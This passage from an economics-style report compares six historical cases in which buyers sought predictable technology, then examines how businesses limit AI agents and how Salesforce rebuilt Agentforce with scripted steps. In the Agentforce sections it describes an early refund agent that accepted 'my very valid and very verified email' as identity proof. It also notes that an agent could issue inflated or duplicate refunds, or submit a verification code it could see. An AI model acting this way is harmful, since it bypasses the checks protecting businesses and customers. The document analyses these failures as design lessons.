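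But lenders had their own reasons to keep scorecards. The scorecards were already in place, the likely gain in accuracy from replacing them was uncertain, and each additional input costs money to check and maintain. FinRegLab also reports that lenders outside the banking system are more likely to use models with thousands of inputs. These lenders have the same duty as banks to give reasons but usually face less supervision, so bank examiners and the banks' own caution must explain part of the difference.

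The law mattered most for rejected applicants, who don't choose the lender's model. A lender has little commercial reason to pay for an explanation to someone it has just turned away. Fraud analysts, who work for the bank that buys the model, got explanations without a statute. Without the law, lenders would probably still have used scorecards for decades, but would have had much less reason to restrict the machine learning that followed.

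The April guidance may help separate the two influences. Large banks can now relax their checks on lending models without being criticised for that alone. If they keep the checks anyway, they probably value them for their own sake.

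## What separated the cases where buyers got their way

Law was only one of the conditions that helped lenders get models they could explain. The table compares the six cases on that condition and five others.

| | Factory controllers | Factory networks | Aircraft electronics | Business databases | Defence computing | Credit models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who paid for a failure?** | The plant | The plant | Passengers, airlines and aircraft makers | The company that owned the records | The armed forces, often not the office that chose the system | The lender, or an applicant it wrongly refused |
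| **Could buyers check first?** | Yes, in their own plants | On paper, but with few products to try | Through calculations, tests and certificates | Partly, through shared benchmarks | Through ratings that could take years | Yes, on past loans |
| **Buyers' share of the vendor's market** | Large, because the product was new | Small | Large for avionics, tiny for chips | Large | Small | Nearly all of it |
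| **Cost of predictability** | Slower than a minicomputer, but far cheaper | Thousands of dollars per computer | Idle capacity and a great deal of evidence | About 50% more for the same speed | Lost speed, missing features, late compilers | Little accuracy, by a vendor's figures |
| **Did law back the demand?** | No | No | Yes | Hardly, before 2002 | Yes, with waivers | Yes for loans, rarely for fraud |
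| **Could mass-market products add it?** | Not at the time | Yes, years later | Ethernet could; multicore chips struggled | Yes | Only some features | Yes |
| **Did buyers get it?** | Yes | Not from token bus | Yes | Yes | Seldom | Yes for loans |

### Who paid, who checked and who could opt out

The cost of a failure helps explain which buyers asked for predictability, but not which of them got it. Plants lost money both when a relay stuck and when a network stalled, yet manufacturers bought programmable controllers and mostly ignored token bus.

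It mattered more whether the people choosing the product also bore the consequences. The Hydra-matic division was picking a controller that its own electricians would have to repair. With Ada, the offices that paid the costs were not the ones that got the savings. Rejected borrowers had no say in the lender's choice of model, so they needed a law to influence it.

Buyers of controllers could also try them before choosing. Hydra-matic's tests continued into 1971, according to Ball, and Morley recalls in Manufacturing Automation that an engineer at Landis had used both the 084 and the PDP-14 before making a choice. By contrast, an agency that wanted an A1 system might wait years for the system to be rated. Aircraft makers can't check their systems by flying them either, but they have calculations and an examiner that everyone accepts.

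A buyer's size matters only relative to the vendor's market. Factories had installed some 2,000 programmable controllers by about 1972, according to an estimate in Control Engineering. If Modicon had filled General Motors' $1 million order by then, that order would have made up 7 to 15 percent of the total. The network General Motors chose had only about 1 percent of the market for local networks. Boeing could make its suppliers use ARINC 629 on the 777, but no avionics company was a big enough customer to keep chip makers producing single-core processors.

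What buyers had to give up for predictability separated the cases more sharply. A plant that bought programmable controllers could get steadier machinery and save money, whereas DEC's secure kernel offered customers a slower computer with missing features.

Where predictability was expensive, legal backing for buyers' demands helped most when the buyers could not exempt themselves. An airline can't carry passengers in an uncertified aircraft, and a lender can't opt out of giving reasons when it denies credit. The Defense Department, by contrast, granted waivers from its own rules.

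Databases fit this explanation less well, because transactions cost more and no law required them. But customers whose databases lacked transactions had to pay programmers to protect the data, which could cost more than a database that had them.

### Needs and demand

Researchers have long argued about whether demand or new technology drives innovation. Chidamber and Kon (1993), in *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success*, review several influential studies that favoured demand. In one, Myers and Marquis (1969) found that the main factor behind successful innovations was the market in 45 percent of cases, manufacturing in 30 percent and a technical opportunity in 21 percent. They counted the first two groups, three-quarters of the total, as responses to demand.

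Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, concluded that such studies defined demand far too broadly. People have endless needs, and almost any successful product meets one. As Chidamber and Kon explain, Mowery and Rosenberg wanted evidence that the demand curve had shifted, meaning customers would now buy more at the same price. They accepted that demand matters, but thought supply did too.

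By that standard, some of the evidence in the six cases is weak. A panel's estimate that the lack of multilevel computers cost $100 million a year measured need, while Honeywell's sales of fewer than 30 SCOMP systems are a better measure of demand. Factories had wanted fewer breakdowns long before 1968. According to Ball, three groups then worked on similar controllers at almost the same time without knowing about one another, which suggests that cheaper electronics prompted the work more than a shift in demand did.

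The evidence of demand is stronger where buyers paid extra for a guarantee they could have skipped. Bank of America did this when it added logging to its airline software, and Amazon's customers do it when they pay for transactions.

Buyers can also benefit from a technology that nobody developed for them. Chidamber and Kon describe how Casey (1976) traced high-fructose corn syrup, a cheap substitute for sugar, to medical research on how cells process food. Factories also benefited by luck when offices' demand for faster networks led to switches that removed collisions.

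### Buyers who are early and buyers who are unusual

A supplier who wants to know what the market will need could ask a *lead user*. Von Hippel (1988), in *Predicting the Source of Innovation*, defines lead users as those who have a need months or years before most of the market does and who stand to gain a lot from a solution. Ordinary users are less helpful when technology changes quickly, because they find it hard to imagine products unlike the ones they know.

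Von Hippel and Glen Urban tested this idea on systems for designing printed circuit boards:

1. They asked experts which trend mattered and settled on denser boards.
2. They surveyed 136 users and identified 38 who were ahead of that trend and less satisfied with existing products. In this group, 87 percent had built their own systems, compared with 1 percent of the others.
3. They asked experts from five lead-user firms to specify a better system, using only features that at least one of the firms already had.
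4. They sent descriptions of this system and its rivals to 173 users and received 71 usable replies.

In those replies, 78.6 percent ranked the lead users' system first and 4.9 percent preferred the best commercial product. Respondents favoured the lead users' system even at twice the price. But they were judging one-page descriptions and spending no money, so the result shows only stated demand.

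Bank of America fits the definition well. It needed a fast transaction system years before vendors could supply one, and many other companies later needed one too. General Motors in the early 1980s had the second characteristic but only part of the first. Other companies later wanted equipment from different makers on one network, but most did not need token bus's guaranteed limit on delay. Agencies that wanted multilevel security had a strong need that hardly spread.

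It is hard to tell an early buyer from an unusual one at the time. Von Hippel's method depends on choosing the right trend first. An expert in 1983 could have correctly predicted that factories would connect their machines and still have recommended token bus.

### When mass-market products absorb the guarantee

The pattern in these cases seems to be that buyers ask for a specialised, predictable product, but a general-purpose one outsells it and later adds guarantees of predictability. Ethernet is the best example, in factories and, through AFDX, in aircraft.

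Two other apparent examples fit less well. NoSQL databases added transactions, but they had not displaced relational databases, which had offered them all along. Lenders can now constrain machine-learning models enough to give reasons for lending decisions, but scorecards and ordinary regressions remain in use. In both cases, a newer technology had to add a guarantee to compete for customers who already had it from an older one.

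Programmable controllers contradict the pattern. These specialised machines took the work from general-purpose minicomputers and have kept most of it for over 50 years, although controllers that run as software on ordinary computers may yet change that. Industrial control as a whole fits the pattern only partly. The Computer History Museum's *Computers in Control* describes how engineers built general-purpose minicomputers and microcomputers into process control systems. Partitioned operating systems in aircraft and the Ada programming language also remain specialised.

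Buyers seem to have had more success when engineers could add the guarantee at one point or in one step. A switch can hold back traffic that would delay a control message, because all the traffic passes through it. A program that trains a model can reject any rule that rewards overdue debt. Other guarantees require examining the whole design, because a covert channel can appear wherever programs share hardware, and any shared part of a multicore chip can delay a program. This distinction fits the cases, but there are too few to test it properly.

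Buyers may also wait a long time and get less than they wanted. General Motors chose token bus in 1983, and EtherCAT did not appear until 2003. Amazon described Dynamo in 2007 and added transactions to DynamoDB in 2018. Even then, the guarantee is often optional, and customers have to pay more for it, turn it on, or plan a whole network's schedule to make it work.

### Why the larger group usually wins

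Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modelled markets in which a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Puffert, in *Path dependence*, gives a numerical example. Two kinds of buyer arrive in random order, and each prefers a different technology. A buyer gets 10 points from the favourite and 8 from the other, plus a point for every ten earlier adopters of the technology they choose. When one technology leads by more than 20 adopters, that lead outweighs the two-point preference and every later buyer chooses it, which economists call *lock-in*.

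If the two groups are equally large, chance decides which technology wins. But suppose the groups are offices, which prefer Ethernet, and factories, which prefer token bus, and 55 percent of buyers are offices. The chance that token bus gets 21 adopters ahead before Ethernet does is

1 ÷ (1 + (0.55 ÷ 0.45)²¹) = 1.5 percent.

In the 1980s, offices probably made up much more than 55 percent of the market. On these assumptions, Ethernet's victory needed no historical accident.

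Specialised products can survive if the benefits of popularity level off. If popularity never adds more than 20 points to a rival's value, a buyer who values a guarantee at 30 points will keep buying the product that offers it. This may be why machine builders still buy EtherCAT and avionics suppliers still write Ada.

Arthur also showed that the worse technology can win. In another of Puffert's examples, technology A starts at 10 points and gains one for every ten adopters, while B starts at 4 and gains three for every ten. Each new buyer chooses A because nobody has adopted B, even though B would be better for everyone once it had more than 30 adopters. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis object, Puffert reports, that B's owner could sell below cost at first and recover the money later. Puffert answers that people often can't tell in time which technology will turn out better.

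Token bus had wealthy backers in General Motors and General Electric, but they could not get enough customers. It is therefore a poor example of a better technology that lost only for lack of early funding.

### How buyers word the request

Government purchasing offers larger samples than this report's six histories. In *Public procurement as policy instrument for innovation*, Czarnitzki, Hünermund and Moshgbar (2018) contrast two requests for street lighting. One specifies 280 lights with 70-watt sodium lamps. The other specifies a given brightness on 18 streets, a minimum lamp life and an 85 percent cut in energy use, and the supplier chooses the lamp.

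In 2009, Germany made it easier for public buyers to require innovation in their contracts. In a sample of 3,410 firms, the share of revenue from new products was about 8.7 percentage points higher at firms with such contracts. Most of these products were new to the firm but already on the market.

Buyers who look only at price may steer suppliers away from new products. Krieger, Pruefer and Strecke (2024), in *Public Procurement Can Hinder Innovation*, found that after German firms won tenders decided on price alone, they earned 10.6 percent less from new or improved products and 3.2 percent more from established ones.

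The strongest evidence comes from the US Air Force, which ran two kinds of research competition side by side. Conventional competitions named a specific product, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft. Open ones let small companies propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. In *Opening up Military Innovation* (2024), Howell, Rathje and colleagues compared companies that barely won with companies that barely lost, since the two groups should otherwise be similar. Winning an open competition raised a company's chance of a later military contract outside the programme by 11.4 percentage points. Winning a conventional one had no such effect, but made the company more likely to win another award from the same programme.

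In 1968, General Motors described what a controller had to do, and suppliers offered different designs. With MAP, it chose a specific technology, token bus, much as the Defense Department chose Ada. Describing the job worked better than choosing the technology in these cases, but Boeing specified its own network for the 777 and got what it wanted because it controlled the whole aircraft.

These studies measure new products, patents and contracts, not predictability. A cautious buyer may welcome a supplier's focus on established products, because other customers have already found many of the faults in them.

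### What six cases cannot show

These cases have detailed histories because they are well known. Products that failed before anyone wrote about them are missing, as are markets where buyers got predictability without a dispute. Chidamber and Kon find a similar bias even in Project SAPPHO, a study that paired successes with failures. Both products in each pair competed for the same market, so the study probably missed new technologies that did not yet have a market.

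Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, and six cases can cover at most six of them, so it is easy to find a condition that seems to explain the results. The cases also overlap. General Motors appears in two, and office Ethernet influenced both factories and aircraft. Counting Ada and secure operating systems as separate cases would raise the share of failures.

Buyers succeeded in aviation and lending, but the law supported them, so the effect of demand is hard to separate from that of regulation. Controllers and databases are better evidence of what buyers can achieve by themselves, though in both cases suppliers also had strong ideas.

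People who agree on the facts of an innovation may still disagree about its cause. Langrish and colleagues (1972), whom Chidamber and Kon quote, considered the same facts about an innovation and gave different answers about where it had come from. For the programmable controller, one historian could credit Morley's memo, another Stone's request and a third the falling price of transistors.

Howell and colleagues could estimate what would have happened without an award because some companies narrowly missed one. None of the six cases allows as clean a comparison, not even fraud versus lending. Token bus has no comparison at all, because we can't observe what would have happened if offices hadn't bought Ethernet in the 1980s.

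## What AI customers ask for and what they buy

Companies that use AI say they want reliable systems, and many of them limit what their AI agents may do. But they also tend to choose the most capable models they can get, and some software companies now accept huge amounts of agent-written code that nobody could have predicted in detail. How much customers will pay for predictability seems to depend mainly on how much it costs them to find a mistake.

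### What companies say in surveys

*AI Adoption Research*, a survey for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, covers 3,500 private businesses with at least five employees, interviewed by telephone between February and May 2025. Sixteen percent used AI, and 80 percent neither used it nor planned to. Interviewers asked non-users, "Which factors, if any, prevent you from adopting AI in your organisation?" They asked users which factors, if any, had prevented them in the past.

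Other surveys put similar questions to narrower groups. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asked for reasons only from firms that had considered AI but did not use it. According to BCCI, the Bulgarian chamber of commerce, the 2025 results exclude firms with fewer than ten employees. The North Carolina Department of Commerce reports answers from businesses in the state with no plans to use AI in the next six months. Firms could give several reasons in each survey.

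| | Who answered | Most common reason | Legal, ethical and privacy reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | All firms | No use for AI, 71% | Unclear regulation, 28%; ethical concerns, 22% |
| EU | Firms that had considered AI but did not use it | Lack of expertise, 70% | Unclear legal consequences, 54%; data protection, 53% |
| North Carolina | Firms with no plans to use AI | Not applicable to the business, 63% | Privacy or security, 22% |

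European firms appear far more worried mostly because Eurostat asked only firms that had considered AI. Data protection holds back only about 8 percent of all EU firms from using AI, according to Euronews (2026).

In its summary, DSIT calls ethical concerns the most significant barrier because 80 percent of the firms that had them rated them as significant. But 22 percent of firms had such concerns, so about 18 percent of all firms rated them as significant. By the same calculation, 44 percent of all firms rated the lack of a use for AI as significant.

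None of the answers on DSIT's list mentions wrong or erratic output. A firm that had avoided AI for that reason would have had to choose "other" or something close, such as ethical concerns. The researchers also held 100 longer interviews, in which people could use their own words. The most common challenges they described in using AI safely were data security and the accuracy of outputs, but most firms said their worries had not stopped or delayed them.

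Instead, AI customers check the results themselves. Of the 700 AI users in the survey, 67 percent reported significant human input or checking and 2 percent reported none. Only a few of the firms interviewed had a set procedure for checking. These customers use their own staff's time to get predictability, and the AI vendor may never hear about it. Most of their answers were about chatbots and writing tools, since only 7 percent of AI users, about 1 percent of all the firms surveyed, used agents.

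*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent figures from the US Census Bureau. About 18 percent of American firms used AI, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. Two-thirds of the firms with AI used it only to help people with their tasks. About 117,000 businesses replied, but the response rate was around 10 percent, so adoption could be overstated if AI users were more likely to answer. Comparisons with earlier years are also difficult because the question covered only "producing goods or services" until November 2025, when the bureau widened it to any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

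Firms' stated plans for AI have become a good guide to what they do. In late 2025, just over 20 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and about 21 percent were. But the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries, according to a TechInformed report on a study by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis.

### How companies limit the agents they use

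The restrictions a company places on its own agent are better evidence of demand for predictability than survey answers about barriers, because the company gives up some of the work the agent could do. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied these restrictions between April and November 2025, using interviews with 20 teams that had built agents and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had an agent in regular use or a pilot.

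In the survey, 68 percent of these agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 percent took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used a structured workflow, which makes their systems scripted agents. One such agent helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. The model decides how to do each task but can't add tasks or change their order.

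Teams also limited the damage an agent could do. One agent investigates faults in live systems and writes reports for engineers, but can't change the systems. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sealed-off test environment where automatic checks examined every change.

The same teams wanted the strongest models. Seventeen of the 20 used proprietary ones, and ten named Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT models. They tried the most powerful models available on their own tasks and kept whichever worked best. Running costs hardly mattered next to the salaries of doctors or senior engineers. The teams bought capable models and wrote ordinary program code around them to add predictability. Vendors have responded. Salesforce, for example, has redesigned its agent product to let customers set more of the steps in advance.

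Reliability was the most common concern. Thirty-eight percent of practitioners chose technical performance, which included reliability, as their top priority, while 17 percent chose compliance and 3 percent chose governance. Practitioners had little interest in the guaranteed maximum delays that factories and aircraft makers wanted. Two-thirds could wait minutes or longer for an answer, because a person would have taken much longer.

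Pan and colleagues found participants largely through their own professional networks and warn against treating the percentages as estimates for all agents. The teams were using models from 2025. Newer models can often finish a software task that would take a skilled person a day, so some of these limits have probably loosened. They will continue to loosen if they were only a way of coping with weak models, but if customers valued being able to step in, they will keep some limits even when the agent rarely fails.

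### What buyers put in contracts

AI contracts are usually confidential, so it is hard to count how many contain a particular term. Customers commonly make four requests related to predictability: a fixed version of the model, notice before it changes, a log of what it does, and compensation when it causes harm.

Customers ask for a fixed version because vendors run the models on their own computers and can replace them overnight. Suppose an insurer tests a model on 1,000 old claims and it handles 970 correctly. The vendor then installs a better version that handles 980 correctly. The new version fixes 25 of the 30 old mistakes but makes 15 new ones, possibly in a kind of claim that the insurer's staff had stopped checking. The change helps a customer who cares only about average accuracy but may hurt one who has built checks around the old mistakes.

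Vendors meet this request in part by selling dated versions with announced retirement dates. A fixed version keeps the same tendencies, though it still isn't deterministic because a model normally chooses its words partly at random. Pan and colleagues found that some teams keep old models running because newer ones break their agents. To keep those agents predictable, the teams maintain two models and forgo the improvements in the new one.

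Notice of changes gives the customer time to repeat its tests. Logs make the system auditable, and the EU's model clauses for public buyers of high-risk AI require suppliers to build them in. A useful log has to record the model version, the instructions, the documents the agent read and every action it took, because a transcript of the conversation alone may not explain why the agent paid the wrong supplier.

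Liability is harder to negotiate. Software vendors commonly cap what they owe at about a year's fees, so a customer who pays $50,000 a year and loses $2 million to an agent's mistake would recover at most $50,000. A higher cap would give the vendor a direct reason to make its agents' failures less severe, but the vendor would also have to raise its price. An architecture practice that DSIT interviewed was still asking who would be liable if an AI tool made a mistake in a building design.

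The best-documented contract term concerns privacy. The team whose agent handles medical records told Pan and colleagues that its contract forbids the model provider from training on those records. Confidential data is a common worry, because 69 percent of the agents in the survey retrieve it. A vendor can meet this term without making the agent more predictable.

### Insurers exclude AI, and the EU postpones its logging rules

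Companies that can't recover a loss from the vendor might try to insure against it. Until recently, a general policy often covered AI by default because it did not mention AI. Fenwick, a law firm, says insurers now prefer to address AI explicitly, more often by excluding it than by covering it.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The main one removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a lawyer who has seen a growing number of insurers ask state regulators to approve their use of these forms. Some insurers go further and exclude every loss that involves AI, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM. These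 filings show that insurers want the option, but not how many policies now contain the exclusion.

Insurers need to estimate how often losses will occur and how large they will be, so their reluctance to cover AI suggests they can't yet estimate either. But the standard exclusion does little to reward customers who make AI more predictable. It applies to any system that learns from data and can create content or responses, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* from Big I, an association of insurance agents. A scripted agent that drafts letters for a person to approve is therefore excluded along with one that sends them unsupervised. Insurers would influence designs more if they sold separate AI cover and charged less for the agent that needs approval.

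The EU's AI Act will require makers of "high-risk" AI, which includes systems for hiring and for assessing credit, to build in automatic logging of events. This requirement, one of the Act's high-risk rules, was due to apply to most such systems in August 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July deferred these rules. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

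The delay may help distinguish buyers' own demand for logs from demand created by regulation. A European company that insists on full logs in 2026 is asking for something the AI Act does not yet require, but it may only be preparing for 2027. Requests for logs on systems that the act will never classify as high-risk would be stronger evidence of buyers' own demand.

### Do sales follow guessing rates?

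A model that invents an answer when it doesn't know one is hard to rely on, and customers can compare models on this. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, publishes a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Its figures for autumn 2026 differ enormously:

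| Model | Effort setting | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% |

Artificial Analysis's current results page also lists a rate of 4 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort, so a customer may be able to change the rate by changing the effort setting.

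Sales don't simply follow the guessing rate, or Google would have taken most of the market and tiny models would be selling well. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1 percent, in an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis. Vendors rarely publish revenue for each model, so outsiders can't trace how sales respond to the rate. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed chose models by how well the models did the teams' own work, so a low guessing rate would have affected their choice only if it improved those results.

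They had good reason to look beyond the rate, because it ignores how much a model knows. Suppose two models each face 1,000 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 800 | 500 |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 100 |
| Declined to answer | 100 | 400 |
| Guessing rate | 100 ÷ 200 = 50% | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% |
| Share of its answers that are wrong | 100 ÷ 900 = 11% | 100 ÷ 600 = 17% |

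Model B has by far the better guessing rate, but the answers it gives customers are more likely to be wrong than Model A's. Model A leads on the benchmark's net score, which adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. GPT-6 Astra led the earlier results on that score.

The rate also doesn't measure an agent's actions. A model could answer "I don't know" to every question about an obscure date and still delete the wrong file. Many companies also connect their models to their own documents, so the models have less to guess.

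Vendors' own figures are hard to compare with these. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent and then, later the same day, 2 percent. OpenAI said it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimate. It used a different measure from Artificial Analysis, so its 2 percent does not contradict Artificial Analysis's figure. But a buyer who saw only the launch page could not have known how the model compared with Google's. Database customers had the same problem until the TPC required auditors for its benchmark.

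When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the benchmark, it said that models should never make up facts, but that attempts which might fail are useful in other work, such as coding. A programmer can check whether the code works by running it.

### Why software companies accept agents they can't foresee

In 2026 GitHub, a Microsoft company, used coding agents to rewrite the runtime of its own agent, Copilot. The runtime, which manages sessions, tools and calls to the language model, went from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. According to Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, the work took about 14.5 weeks and the AI cost roughly $120,000, or 15 cents a line, excluding salaries. One engineer, Stephen Toub, led the work, while teammates built the connections to other software and reviewed the changes. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime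 to Rust, using Copilot*, says that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before coding agents.

The agents produced about 55,000 lines a week. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need 4,000 hours, or about two working years, to read the resulting code, and Jovanović says no human read all of it. GitHub therefore needed other grounds for trusting the code. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) describes automated tests, human review and a changeover in 128 batches. Rust parts worked alongside the remaining TypeScript, and GitHub kept releasing new versions during the changeover. In GitHub's benchmarks, the new runtime was at least three times as fast as the old one.

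A rewrite suits this method unusually well because the old program already defines the right behaviour, so engineers can give both versions the same input and compare the results. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, also moved to Rust in 2026. Its tests were written in TypeScript, a different language from the old program, so they worked unchanged on the new one (Willison, 2026). The Rust compiler also caught many memory errors before any tests ran. GitHub and Bun's developers could predict much about what code would pass their checks, even though they could not predict what the agents would write.

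GitHub sells Copilot, so it had a reason to publicise a success. A longer record from another Microsoft team includes the failures. Over ten months, the team behind .NET, a widely used programming platform, received 878 proposed changes from Copilot's coding agent and accepted 535, according to a summary on daily.dev. The summary gives a success rate of 67.9 percent, which presumably excludes about 90 proposals still open. The success rate was highest for removing old code (84.7 percent) and lowest for making programs faster (54.5 percent).

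Few factories would keep a controller that failed a third of the time, but the .NET team could tolerate such an agent because a rejected proposal changes nothing in the product. However, reviewing proposals has replaced writing code as the team's bottleneck. About two-thirds of the lines the agent added were tests, but tests can't remove all of the review work, because an agent that misunderstands what a program should do can write a test that its incorrect code passes.

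One of the main reasons to get predictability early is that replacing an architecture later is expensive, and cheaper rewriting may also weaken that reason. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists Shopify, X and Discord among the companies that have recently rewritten major products or begun to. A company that regrets giving its agent too much freedom may now be able to rebuild the code around the vendor's model in weeks if it has good tests, but it can't rebuild the model itself.

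### Work where mistakes are costly to find

The agent that seeks insurers' approval for treatment has no equivalent of a test suite. Its developers told Pan and colleagues that they learn of its errors only from their consequences, such as financial losses or delays for patients. Lenders also learn of their mistakes late, and banks have so far mostly kept generative AI out of lending decisions.

A rough calculation shows why these buyers should value predictability more. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. A nurse can check a case for $10, so checking them all costs $10,000. If the agent were predictable enough that all its errors fell within 200 recognisable cases, the nurse could check only those for $2,000, saving the buyer $8 a case. If an automatic test could check each case for 5 cents, the same improvement would save only 4 cents a case, and the buyer would probably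 choose a more capable agent instead.

The calculation assumes that mistakes harm the buyer. But when a clinic's agent delays treatment, most of the harm may fall on the patient, who has no say in choosing the agent. A clinic in this position may check too little and spend too little on predictability, as lenders might have done if the law had not required them to give rejected applicants reasons.

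Companies are trying to make checking cheaper in this kind of work too. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 74 percent of the teams that described their methods relied on people to check the agent's output, and 52 percent used another language model as a judge. Every interviewed team with such a judge also kept human reviewers. On some of these teams, the judge scores its confidence in each answer, and people review the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. If they sample one in twenty, they will not see 95 percent of the mistakes that the judge confidently approves.

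## How AI vendors have made agents more predictable

Companies had been writing their own code around language models, and vendors now sell ready-made versions of it. Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customer service, rebuilt its agent product, Agentforce, after the first version behaved erratically. Other vendors and researchers restrict what a model can write, make its answers repeatable or check its actions before they run.

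### How the first Agentforce agents failed

In the first version, a language model made every decision. It worked out what the customer wanted, chose the next action and wrote the reply. Salesforce now acknowledges that the agent could handle two identical requests differently, so a process that worked in testing might fail in use. The agent also kept no record of completed steps. It could send customers back to a step they had already finished, or lose what they had said and make them start again.

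A side question could be enough to take an agent off task. In *Agentforce's Agent Graph*, Mui gives the example of a home builder's agent that helps people fill in an inquiry form. If someone asks about the weather in Austin, the agent can lose track of the form.

Agents also skipped instructions. According to the financial site LongPort, Agentforce's chief technology officer said that models start to omit instructions when given more than eight. Vivint, a home security company with 2.5 million customers, instructed its agent to send a satisfaction survey after every conversation, but the agent sometimes failed to send it. Vivint and Salesforce solved this with a "deterministic trigger", which is ordinary code that sends the survey every time.

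In *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable*, Mui, who leads Agentforce's software engineering, recalls a test of an early refund agent. An engineer typed "my very valid and very verified email" instead of an address, and the agent accepted this as proof of identity and prepared to pay the refund.

The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes a marketing executive: "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago." Salesforce denied that it was backtracking. Most of these accounts come from Salesforce, which was by then promoting the replacement, but a vendor has little reason to invent faults in a product it has already sold.

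### A refund request, step by step

The new Agentforce became generally available in February 2026. Customers write their agents in a language called Agent Script, in which logic instructions run as code and prompt instructions go to a language model. Salesforce's software turns the script into a graph of steps and tracks each conversation's progress.

Salesforce's *Agent Script Reference* includes a training example for a fictional food delivery company. Suppose a customer writes that her $30 dinner arrived cold and she wants her money back:

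| Step | Done by |
|---|---|
| 1. Recognise that the message is about a refund | Model |
| 2. Check whether she has proved who she is, and send her to verification if not | Code |
| 3. Ask for her email address and request a verification code | Model |
| 4. Create the verification code and email it | Code |
| 5. Find the verification code in her reply and submit it | Model |
| 6. Compare the two verification codes and record whether they match | Code |
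| 7. Decide whether to give a refund, and fill in the amount and reason | Model |
| 8. Add her customer number from the stored record and create the refund | Code |
| 9. Tell her what has happened | Model |

The "very verified email" would now fail at step 6. But the example seems to leave a gap. Its settings also let the model see the verification code that step 4 creates, so the model could in principle submit that code at step 5 without waiting for the customer. A company using the script for real refunds should hide the code from the model.

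Step 7 is a bigger risk. The model could refund $300 for a $30 dinner, and the code would pay it to a correctly verified customer. Salesforce's *Agent Script Pattern* shows how to reduce this risk by hiding an action from the model until certain conditions hold, such as the order still being within the return period. The model can't use an action that isn't on its list. The company could also have code look up the order's price and reject any larger refund.

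Salesforce warns of two other problems. If the conditions for an action still hold after the agent has used it, the model may use it again, which in this case would give the customer two refunds. To prevent this, the script has to record the refund and then hide the action. The platform also skips any checks that come after the model's reply if the action's result goes straight to the customer, as it does with the refund action in the training example. Engineers can find such faults by reading the script, as electricians could by reading a ladder diagram.

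Salesforce's *A Practical Guide to Reliable AI Agents That Work* promises that scripts get such rules right "every time". That is believable for the coded steps, but it doesn't cover step 7. The company has also published an overall figure. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, put its agents' accuracy at about 93 percent in 2025, as Morgan recalls in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*

Sales figures so far provide little evidence about scripting. The Decoder reported that Agentforce was on course for more than $500 million a year, while Constellation Research's *Salesforce Bets on the Rise of the Agentic Enterprise* (2025) estimated that fewer than 10 percent of Salesforce's customers used it at scale. Both figures date from before the new version was generally available.

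### Why it helps to give the model fewer steps

Suppose a process has twenty steps and a model gets each one right 95 percent of the time. The chance that it gets all twenty right is

0.95²⁰ = 36 percent.

If error-free code takes over twelve of the steps, the model has only eight left to get right:

0.95⁸ = 66 percent.

This calculation assumes that the steps fail independently, and often they don't. If one customer in twenty writes so unclearly that every step fails, and no step fails for anyone else, then each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, and so does the whole process. Early mistakes also cause later ones. *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) describes agents handling insurance claims that chose the wrong type of claim at the start, then asked the wrong questions and reached the wrong decision on coverage.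 If those count as three separate failures, the formula underestimates how often the whole process succeeds. It overestimates this if engineers measure each step by itself and the model does worse at the end of a long conversation.

The benefit also depends on which steps become code, and companies will start with the simple ones. If the model already got each of the twelve steps right 99 percent of the time, scripting them would raise the overall success rate only from 59 to 66 percent.

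Some buyers need a success rate far above 66 percent. In TechTarget's *Salesforce Agentforce head discusses future of AI agents*, Madhav Thattai, who runs Agentforce, says some industries follow their procedures 99.9 percent of the time. An agent with eight model steps could match that only if the model failed at each step no more than about once in 8,000 attempts. A company would have to script nearly everything or check the model's work.

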